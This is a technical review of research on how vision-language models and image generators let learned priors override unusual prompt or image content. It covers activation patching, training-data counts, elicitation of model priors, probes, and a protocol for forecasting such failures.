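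The missing measurement is hard to make. When a model receives both a passage and an image, a researcher can remove one to measure the effect of the other. When the image is the only evidence, measuring its effect means asking the model the question, which produces the decision the forecast was supposed to predict. A forecast would need a substitute measurement, such as the size of the object. On four models, shrinking the object to half its size lowered the log-odds of the answer the image supports by 0.60 to 1.08.

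Unmeasured evidence can also make the prior look less important than it is. Across the eleven models, the prior's weight b was between 0.09 and 0.24, whereas Bayes' rule gives it a weight of 1. Even if every decision followed Bayes' rule exactly, a fit across images would give a weight below 1 if the strength of the evidence varied from image to image and the formula left that variation out. If the evidence followed a logistic distribution with a standard deviation of about 9 on the log-odds scale, the fitted weight would be 0.2. The data are consistent with some such effect, since the prior's weight was larger when Vankadaru and DuTell changed the prior for a single item, keeping the image the same, than when they compared different items.

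Two other differences make the results look further apart than they are. The 0.86 and the 10% are on different scales, because R² measures how well a formula predicts a graded preference, while deviance here measures how well it predicts which of two answers wins. Vankadaru and DuTell also kept only items on which the usual answer won without an image. This was necessary to create a conflict, but it removed the weakest priors and left less variation for the prior to explain.

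The second experiment is the closer parallel to predicting whether a generator will draw a snowy beach. The prompt is the only evidence, and the direct way to find out how strongly it favours snow is to run the model.

### Where the override happens inside a model

Another way to forecast an override is to examine the model's internal values as it runs. Vankadaru and DuTell made a grey copy of each image, which weakens the evidence for the unexpected object. To locate that evidence in the model, they ran the model on the original image and replaced its internal values with those from the grey copy, one eighth of the layers at a time. If replacing the values in some layers had the same effect as showing the model the grey image, the evidence must have been in those layers.

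In the early layers, the evidence was at the positions that represent the image. By the late layers, it had mostly moved to the position where the model produces its answer. This shift happened between 53% and 74% of the way through the network, depending on the model. It happened at about the same depth when the image agreed with the prior, so overrides seem to occur through the same mechanism the model ordinarily uses to read images.

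Attention heads, which copy information from one position to another, complete this route. The researchers used half the items to find the 20 heads that contributed most to the image's answer, then tested those heads on the other half. Replacing the heads' output with its average reversed 4% to 25% of the decisions that had favoured the image in seven of the eight types of network they studied. Doing the same to random sets of heads from the same layers reversed at most 6.5%.

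Strengthening the heads was less effective than this might suggest. Tripling how far each head's output departed from its average recovered 12% to 33% of the overridden items across nine models. On a second set of images, the same heads did better than random ones on only five of the nine models, and strengthening them caused more new errors than the researchers' own standard allowed.

Weakening the prior might work better than strengthening the image. Vankadaru and DuTell cite work by Lietzow and colleagues, who found attention heads that carry the prior's answer in three model families. Switching those heads off reversed most answers that came from the prior. That experiment used a different setup, which compared prompts, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

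The internal values give a better forecast than clarity and prior strength. The researchers compared how strongly the values at the answer position, three quarters of the way through the network, pointed to each candidate answer. This comparison predicted the final decision with an AUROC of 0.57 for the weakest model and 0.93 for the two strongest. It can indicate an override before the answer appears, but only after the model has processed the image and done most of its computation. It also requires knowing both candidate answers, including the one that the image supports.

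### Showing the model examples first

Users can't adjust attention heads in a commercial model, but they can put worked examples in the prompt. Wang and colleagues had two people check edited pictures of three-legged animals and oddly shaped traffic signs, then used the accepted pictures to test this remedy. Before each question, they showed the model other pictures with the right answers, such as a five-legged dog labelled "5". The model had to count legs, name an animal's colour, identify a sign's shape, or judge an object's direction or its position relative to another object.

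Sixteen examples raised the accuracy of the largest Qwen3-VL model, which has 235 billion parameters, by 27.2 points on images that contradicted its prior and by 2.9 points on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on contradictory images and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. This difference suggests that the examples did more than teach the models how to format an answer, which should have helped about equally on both kinds of image. Models of around 30 billion parameters from five families all improved, by 9.7 to 30.3 points over the two kinds of image combined. Small models gained less, and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL got worse at contradictory images on the direction task.

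The examples seem to have changed which parts of the picture influenced the answer. When the picture shows a three-legged peacock, some of the model's internal representations of the image correspond to "peacock" and others to "leg". After 16 examples, the model attended less to the "peacock" representations and more to the "leg" ones. To test whether the animal representations contributed to the errors, the researchers blocked them without giving any examples. The counting accuracy of Gemma-4, Google's open model, rose from 40.9% to 58.8%, and blocking an equal number of random parts of the image helped less. Recognising the animal therefore seems to bias the answer towards the usual count.

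Wang and colleagues conclude that the examples help a model use visual evidence it already has. The examples may also have changed the model's expectations, because half of them showed altered images wherever possible. A model that has just seen several animals with the wrong number of legs may expect another. This would explain why accuracy on ordinary animals fell by 6 to 7 points in the counting task, while accuracy on altered animals rose by about 30. Giving the model only ordinary examples would help separate the two explanations, since they would demonstrate the task without suggesting that altered animals are common.

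Examples helped less with animals that had four or five legs, which were harder for the models to count. The researchers also tested groups of 8 to 16 plain shapes, which have no usual number. Examples did not reliably improve these counts, and for some totals, including 10 and 15, accuracy was lower with examples than without them. A large gain from examples therefore suggests that a prior was hiding an ability the model already had, while no gain may mean that the model can't do the task.

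## Estimating prior strength before generation

The internal activations of a vision-language model can indicate an override before the answer appears, but by then the model has done most of its computation. A researcher could try to predict the override earlier by counting how often each kind of scene appears in the training data, or by sampling or examining the model before it starts on the request.

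### Concept frequency and co-occurrence frequency

The concept frequency of an object is the number of training examples that contain it. The co-occurrence frequency of several objects is the number of examples that contain all of them. Suppose a collection of 10 million captioned pictures has 200,000 with a beach, 150,000 with snow and 50 with both. If beaches and snow were unrelated, about 3,000 pictures would have both. Ni and colleagues call this pattern, in which the parts are common but the pairing is nearly absent, "compositional rarity".

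Prior strength depends on the ratio of two co-occurrence counts, because the prior odds compare the usual scene with the requested one. If 50,000 of the beach pictures are sunny and 50 show snow, the odds against snow are 1000 to 1, as in the earlier illustration. Concept frequency is closer to a measure of evidence, because a model that trained on many pictures of snow had more chances to learn what the word means.

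*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma et al., 2025) tests whether the frequency of concepts in training data predicts success on new combinations of them. CLIP, the network behind the CLIP score, had to find the right picture for a caption or the right caption for a picture. The researchers searched for 945 nouns in the training data of each version of CLIP. They counted an object only if the caption named it and an image-tagging program also found it in the picture. They selected test samples whose objects all appeared in the training data, but never together.

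For each sample, the researchers took the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies. For a beach and snow, that would be √(200,000 × 150,000), or about 173,000. The geometric mean gives a rare object more influence than an ordinary average would. For frequencies of 100 and 1,000,000, the geometric mean is 10,000, while the ordinary average is about 500,000.

In image search, CLIP ranked the right image in its top ten about as often for unseen combinations of objects as for familiar ones. Its success rose steadily with the objects' average frequency in the training data, for training sets of 3 million to 400 million image-text pairs. Every fit was statistically significant, but a trend that is significant across a whole test set may still rank individual samples poorly.

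Some of the "unseen" combinations were probably in the training data, because the method would not count the snow in a picture of a snowy beach if the caption mentioned only the beach. Retrieving a picture is also an easier test of the prior than generating one, because CLIP chooses among existing pictures and cannot fill in a sunny beach. The result suggests that concept frequency predicts whether a model can recognise the parts of a request, which is necessary but not sufficient for avoiding an override.

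### Rare concepts in an image generator

*Imbalance in Balance* (2025) examines the same question in image generation. The researchers trained their own diffusion model on 31 million captioned images so that they could count how often each noun appeared. They chose six nouns evenly spaced in log frequency, combined them into 15 pairs and wrote five captions for each pair. They then used a vision-language model to check whether each generated image contained both things in the right relationship. Success rose with noun frequency, and the paper calls the rare nouns that combined poorly "inert concepts".

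The researchers used six nouns, each in only 25 captions, and did not test the trend on new ones. A failure could also be a missing object, a wrong relationship or a default scene, so the trend concerns failures in general.

Another experiment in the same paper changed the training data directly. The researchers took a model that had never seen two particular concepts and trained it further on pictures of each, none of which contained both. They then asked for the two together in 25 captions:

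| Pair | Pictures of the common concept | Pictures of the rare concept | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piano and submarine | 3,000 | 30 | 16% |
| Piano and submarine | 15,000 | 150 | 20% |
| Piano and submarine | 150 | 150 | 56% |
| Volcano and twins | 1,000 | 100 | 28% |
| Volcano and twins | 5,000 | 500 | 20% |
| Volcano and twins | 500 | 500 | 64% |

Five times as much data in the same proportions made no clear difference. Removing 99% of the piano pictures raised the success rate from 20% to 56%, even though the number of submarine pictures stayed the same. The balance between the concepts therefore mattered more than the number of examples, as expected from the odds form.

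However, this test does not isolate the effect of the prior. If both models trained for equally long, the balanced model was trained on each submarine picture about 50 times as often, because submarines made up half its data instead of 1%. It may have learned submarines better, which would mean stronger evidence. Counting the failed pictures that showed only a piano would help to separate this explanation from the effect of the prior.

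### From counts to priors to overrides

If training data causes overrides by creating a prior, training-data counts should predict the prior, and the prior should account for the link between counts and overrides. Vankadaru and DuTell tested this on five of their vision-language models, using images that contradict expectation, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder.

They searched Dolma, a public 2.6-trillion-token collection of web text and other writing. For each unfinished statement, they found the longest run of final words, typically four, that occurred at least 50 times followed by the expected answer. They then counted how often the same words preceded the answer that the image supports. Their predictor was the logarithm of the ratio of the two counts, which estimates the log prior odds.

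This ratio had a rank correlation of 0.50 to 0.54 with the prior each model showed without an image. Controlling for each answer's overall frequency and the type of attribute lowered the correlation only to between 0.42 and 0.47, so the counts reflected the context of the statement as well as the popularity of words such as "parrot".

The ratio also predicted overrides, until the model's own prior entered the calculation:

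| Model | Effect of the corpus ratio on the log-odds of an override | Effect after allowing for the prior |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| BakLLaVA | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2-Vision | 0.55 | 0.29 |

Each effect is for a rise of one standard deviation in the ratio. Vankadaru and DuTell conclude that most of the effect passes through the prior. This holds for four models in the table, but for Llama 3.2-Vision the share is just under half. The remaining effect was clearly above zero only for Llama. When the researchers repeated the counts in RedPajama, another public collection, it was not clearly above zero for any model.

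The counts would be weak predictors. An effect of 0.37 to 0.55 corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.60 to 0.65 if the ratio has a bell-shaped distribution, and these effects come from fitting the items rather than predicting new ones. But the result supports the causal explanation that common phrases produce a strong expectation that overrides the image.

The relationship between counts and the prior did not hold for every kind of fact. For pictures of objects in the wrong colour, the correlation was 0.12 to 0.17 after controlling for word frequency, below the minimum of 0.3 that the researchers had set in advance.

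### Obstacles to counting

Developers seldom release their training data. *Imbalance in Balance* assembled its own collection partly because even generators with downloadable weights come without theirs. Dolma and RedPajama are collections of similar web text that stand in for the training data of the models that Vankadaru and DuTell tested, and any difference between a stand-in and the real data weakens the correlation. Even counts from the real data can be poor predictors. In the Pythia language models, whose training text is public, such counts explained only about 5% of the variation in how easily a document could change an answer.

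Even when the data is public, searches can undercount a concept because they miss synonyms. A search for "snowy beach" misses "a frozen shoreline" and "the coast in January". Wiedemer and colleagues reduced different forms of a word to one, which groups "beach" with "beaches" but not with "shore". Broad categories can lead to overcounting, because a search for "glass" will count windows along with wine glasses.

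The most serious obstacle to estimating a prior is that captions omit what everyone expects. In the earlier example, sunny beach pictures outnumber snowy ones by 50,000 to 50, or 1,000 to 1. If captions mention the sun for only 2% of the sunny pictures but mention snow for every snowy one, the ratio in the captions is 1,000 to 50, or 20 to 1. The more obvious the default, the more a count of captions understates it. This may be why the colour test failed, since people rarely write that a banana is yellow.

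An image tagger can find what captions leave out. In Wiedemer and colleagues' data, 17% to 44% of samples contained a combination absent from the training data when the task was to find a picture for a caption, compared with 89% to 98% when the task was to find a caption for a picture. The researchers attribute the difference to background objects that appear in the pictures but only sometimes in the captions. Longer captions should reduce this gap. *Imbalance in Balance* uses rewritten captions that average 100 words.

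### Sampling with the unusual element removed

The simplest way to estimate a model's prior is to delete the unusual element from the request and count how often it still appears in the output. For "a snowy beach with waves", this means generating many pictures of "a beach with waves" and counting the snowy ones. The output reflects all the model's training data, including the parts outsiders can't inspect. The stereotype and clock tests both measured defaults this way.

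The method is imprecise for the strong priors that matter most. If none of 300 pictures has snow, the true share could still be as high as 1% at the 95% confidence level. The odds against snow are then at least 99 to 1, but they could be 100,000 to 1. Showing that snow appears in fewer than one picture in 1,000 takes about 3,000 pictures with no snow. If a prompt rewriter is on, the count also reflects whatever the rewriter adds to the shorter prompt.

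Small counts are not a problem when a model gives access to token probabilities, because a single run gives a probability even for a very unlikely answer. Vankadaru and DuTell measured priors from these probabilities and tested the effect of wording by adding prefixes such as "In general," to the statement. Across five wordings, the reliability of a single measurement was 0.91 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Noise in the measured prior therefore can't explain why their forecast was weak.

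*Imbalance in Balance* suggests a possible shortcut for diffusion models, using the distance between a network's prompted and unprompted predictions to estimate how often a concept appears in the training data. The unprompted prediction is an average over the training data, weighted by frequency. If 99% of the data shows concept A and 1% shows concept B, that average lies 1% of the way from A's prediction to B's, so the distance is small for A and large for B. The researchers compared eight nouns at the noisiest step, before any picture had formed. The rare ones, such as "gramophone" and "greenfinch", generally had larger distances than "man" and "cat".

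The paper's formula implies a weaker relationship between distance and frequency than the inverse proportionality the paper concludes. The formula multiplies the distance by 1 minus the concept's share of the data. This factor is 0.999 for a concept in 0.1% of the pictures and 0.9999 for one in 0.01%, so it hardly distinguishes rare concepts from very rare ones. Differences in how unusual the concepts look could easily outweigh it. The measure also applies to single concepts. A related measure for whole prompts, the angle between the rare and common directions of guidance, barely separated Mochi's failures from its successes.

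### Iterated elicitation

Leaving the detail open sometimes fails to reveal a language model's prior, because the model refuses to speculate or gives a stock answer. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, adapted a method that psychologists use on people. To estimate GPT-4's prior over lifespans, they gave it a man's current age and asked it to predict his lifespan. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, put it in a fresh prompt, and repeated the process 12 times.

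Each prompt carries only a little information about the previous answer, so the starting answer matters less with each step and the answers come to follow the model's prior. Suppose a model expects snow 10% of the time and receives a one-word clue that is "white" for 80% of snowy scenes and 20% of sunny ones. If the chain starts with snow, the first clue is probably "white". Bayes' rule gives a 31% chance of snow after "white" and 3% after the other clue, so the average chance of snow in the next answer is 25%. It falls to 13% and then 10% in the following two answers, and stays there. The same would happen with any informative clue, provided that the researcher generates the clues with the right probabilities and the model samples its answers in proportion to the posterior.

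Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains for each of several quantities, including the running times of films and the lengths of pharaohs' reigns. The chains settled within 1 to 11 steps. The resulting priors broadly resembled those earlier studies had found in people, although the researchers could compare them only by eye.

The researchers also tested whether the elicited prior predicted other judgments. GPT-4 estimated how strongly a protein affects a gene, given the number of DNA samples in which the gene was active with and without the protein. The researchers then computed what a Bayesian observer would answer with the elicited prior and with a flat prior, which treats every strength as equally likely. When the protein could activate the gene, both sets of predictions correlated almost equally with GPT-4's answers (0.86 and 0.85). When it could suppress the gene, the elicited prior had a higher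 correlation (0.79 against 0.72) but a slightly larger typical error (0.27 against 0.26). Overall, the elicited prior was only a little better than the flat one, possibly because the data in these tasks were clear enough to leave the prior little influence.

The method's key assumption, as Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge, is that the model behaves roughly like a Bayesian. An elicited prior might also differ from the one the model uses in a real task. *AutoElicit* (2024) proposes checking this directly by giving the model many inputs and fitting a simple formula to its predictions. The fitted coefficients show the model's implicit assumptions, which a researcher can compare with the elicited prior. The check works only if the formula suits the model's behaviour.

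None of these studies used iterated elicitation to forecast overrides. A similar chain could be built for an image generator by having a second model write a short caption for each picture, then using that caption as the generator's next prompt. But the captioning model would add its own biases, and a generator with strong guidance doesn't sample from the posterior, so the chain could converge to something other than the generator's prior.

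### Predicting a prompt's difficulty from its words

Instead of estimating the prior, a researcher can train a program to recognise difficult prompts. Poesina, Costache and colleagues (2024), in *PQPP*, collected human ratings of pictures for 10,200 prompts. All but 200 were captions from COCO, and the rest came from DrawBench, a set of harder test prompts. Two generators, GLIDE and Stable Diffusion XL, each drew two pictures per prompt. The researchers trained their predictors on 6,080 prompts and tested them on 2,080 others. The table gives the correlation between the predicted and actual ratings:

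| Predictor | GLIDE | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| Number of possible word meanings | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| BERT, trained on ratings of the same generator | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| BERT, trained on ratings of the other generator | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| CLIP, which also sees the pictures | 0.65 | 0.38 |

BERT, a small language model given only the prompt, explains about a third of the variation for GLIDE and 8% for the newer Stable Diffusion XL, much more than counting words does. Stable Diffusion XL may be harder to predict because the average of two pictures per prompt is noisy. When BERT was tested on a generator it had not been trained on, it explained only 2% to 3%, so most of what it had learned was evidently about the weaknesses of one generator.

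These ratings are a poor measure of prior override. A picture received the top mark if it showed more than half of the concepts in the prompt. A sunny beach with waves has two of the three concepts in "a snowy beach with waves", so a picture could receive the top mark even if the prior had completely overridden "snowy". The COCO captions also rarely conflict with a prior, because they describe ordinary photographs. Poesina and colleagues note that prompts about rare situations and objects tended to be difficult, but they did not test rarity as a predictor.

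Their data also limits what we can infer about generators from the CLIP study. For the same prompts, the researchers measured how well CLIP and another model, BLIP-2, found matching photographs. Success at finding pictures correlated with success at generating them at only 0.07 to 0.14, depending on the measure, so a predictor that works for one task could fail at the other.

### Reading internal states

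Internal values differ between models even when the prompt is the same. Researchers usually read these values with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict an outcome from the values at a chosen place in the network. In *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) found a direction in language models' representation of the input that predicts whether the response will comply with an instruction. Shifting the values along this direction made the models comply more often than random shifts did, without lowering the quality of the responses.

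The direction was more closely related to how the prompt was phrased than to how hard the task was. In the odds form, it therefore seems to measure the evidence more than the prior. It could help someone choose among wordings of the same request, but might be less useful for comparing different requests, such as a snowy beach and a snowy mountain.

Later studies give a better idea of how accurate these estimates are, though they mostly predict wrong answers rather than ignored instructions. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) trained probes on language models' last-layer activations from just before the first token of an answer. The probes' AUROC was 0.61 to 0.87 for instruction-tuned models and 0.50 to 0.63 for Llama models without that tuning. The paper also reports an AUROC of up to 0.999 in multiple-choice tests, but that detector uses the probability of the correct option, so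 it can't serve as a forecast when the answer isn't already known.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) also predicts success before generation. The researchers chose the layer and position for each probe first, then used the test set once. The main results come from linear probes, which compute a fixed weighted sum of the model's internal values, but the researchers also built nonlinear probes to capture patterns that such a sum would miss. A baseline that uses only the number of words in the prompt shows whether a probe has merely learned that long questions are hard.

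*Knowing Before Saying* (2025) compared probes with a stronger baseline, BERT, which uses only the text, at predicting whether a model's step-by-step reasoning would reach the right answer. On AQuA, a set of algebra questions, BERT was right 60% of the time and a probe on Llama-3.1-8B 69.4%. On two other sets of maths problems, the probe on the same model did about as well as BERT, so the model's internal values added little to what could be predicted from the text.

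The choice of baseline can change how impressive a probe looks. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examined how models represent the ranking that determines which instruction should prevail. Its best probe scored 0.97, but surface features of the examples alone gave 0.80. Reading the internal values therefore added 17 points, while a comparison with guessing would suggest 47. The paper also argues that a successful probe is unsurprising, because something inside a model must differ if it produces two different outcomes.

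*Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) tests models that control robots, using 256 scenes with several objects and a separate instruction for each object. It removes surface clues by keeping the opening image identical, pixel by pixel, for every instruction in a scene, so a probe that identifies the target object must use the effect of the instruction. The same approach would suit image generators. With the same starting noise for "a snowy beach" and "a sunny beach", a probe could test how far the word "snowy" had changed the internal values after the first step.

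### What a weak predictor is worth

Many of these predictors have an AUROC between 0.6 and 0.9. Suppose 250 of 1,000 requests will fail, and a predictor gives every request a risk score. Assume the scores of failures and successes follow bell curves of equal width, and failures score higher on average. With an AUROC of 0.65, the two averages are 0.54 standard deviations apart.

A user who is willing to flag 20% of the successes by mistake would set the threshold 0.84 standard deviations above their average. That threshold is 0.30 standard deviations above the average of the failures, so it catches about 38% of them. The user flags 150 successes and 96 failures, and about 39% of the flagged requests fail, compared with 25% overall. The calculation for other values of the AUROC is similar:

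| AUROC | Failures caught, out of 250 | Share of flagged requests that fail | Share of unflagged requests that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.65 | 96 | 39% | 20% |
| 0.76 | 141 | 48% | 15% |
| 0.87 | 193 | 56% | 9% |

At 0.65, most flagged requests succeed and most failures go unflagged. Even so, checking the 246 flagged requests finds about 34 more failures than checking 246 requests chosen at random, which would find about 62.

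Whether the flag is useful depends on how much a check costs and how much catching a failure saves. Suppose a check costs 30 cents and catching a failure saves a dollar. Checking all 1,000 pictures would cost $300 and save $250, so without the flag it is best to check none. Checking only the flagged pictures would cost about $74 and save $96. The flag helps here because a check is worthwhile when the chance of failure is above 30%, and that threshold lies between the failure rates for unflagged and flagged requests. If a check cost 10 cents, the user should check every picture, and if it cost 50 cents, the user should check none, so the flag would make no difference at either price.

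The flags are less reliable when failures are rare. If only 50 of the 1,000 requests fail, the same predictor and threshold flag 190 successes and 19 failures, so 91% of the flags are false alarms.

### A protocol for a fair forecast

To test whether failures can be predicted, researchers should fix how they measure the prior before generating any images for the test requests. For each request, they should write down the usual alternative and the prompt with the unusual element removed. They also need to set the number of samples, the guidance scale and the treatment of zero counts, and turn off any prompt rewriter. Otherwise they can keep adjusting the measure until it matches the failures, the flexibility that Bowers and Davis criticised in Bayesian models of perception.

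The strength of the evidence must be measured separately, on scenes where the prior is weak. Suppose half of a generator's pictures of "a mountain" have snow, and 98% do when the prompt is "a snowy mountain". The odds of snow have gone from 1:1 to 49:1, so "snowy" has an evidence ratio of about 49. If the odds against snow are 1000:1 for an ordinary beach prompt, the forecast for a snowy beach is 1000/49, or about 20:1 against. The forecaster can calculate this without running the request. The calculation assumes that "snowy" has the same effect on beaches as on mountains, and the test would show how often such assumptions hold.

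Convenient substitutes for this measurement may not work. Vankadaru and DuTell used CLIP to measure how clearly each picture showed the unexpected object. CLIP favoured the right answer for 81% of the clean pictures, but when its scores replaced the level of blur or noise in the forecast, the forecast explained at most 7% of the deviance on new items. For one of the three models, it did worse than predicting the average rate every time.

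Tests on new requests should hold out whole families of related requests, so that the objects and attributes are entirely new. Otherwise, a forecast fitted on "a snowy beach" can succeed on "a snowy seashore" through memorization. The tests should also include at least one new model, given how much BERT's accuracy fell when it was applied to another generator. The new model can have its own measurements of prior and evidence, but the formula that combines them should stay the same.

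Researchers should then generate several images for each request, each from different starting noise. Judges who have not seen the forecast should sort the images by whether they show the requested scene, the usual one or something else. Scoring the last group separately would show whether the forecast predicts overrides in particular or just difficult prompts.

The forecast also has to beat simple alternatives on the same requests, including predictions based on the overall failure rate, the length of the prompt, the number of objects in it, or a small language model given only the text. Comparing it with a forecast from the prior alone shows whether measuring the evidence improves the forecast enough to justify the effort.

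A small test can't show how well a predictor works. If 25 of 100 requests fail, a measured AUROC of 0.65 has a margin of error of about ±0.13, so the predictor could be nearly useless or fairly good. With 1,000 requests and the same failure rate, the margin is about ±0.04. That is small enough to distinguish the predictor from guessing, but not from a word-count baseline that scores 0.62, unless the researchers compare the two predictors request by request.
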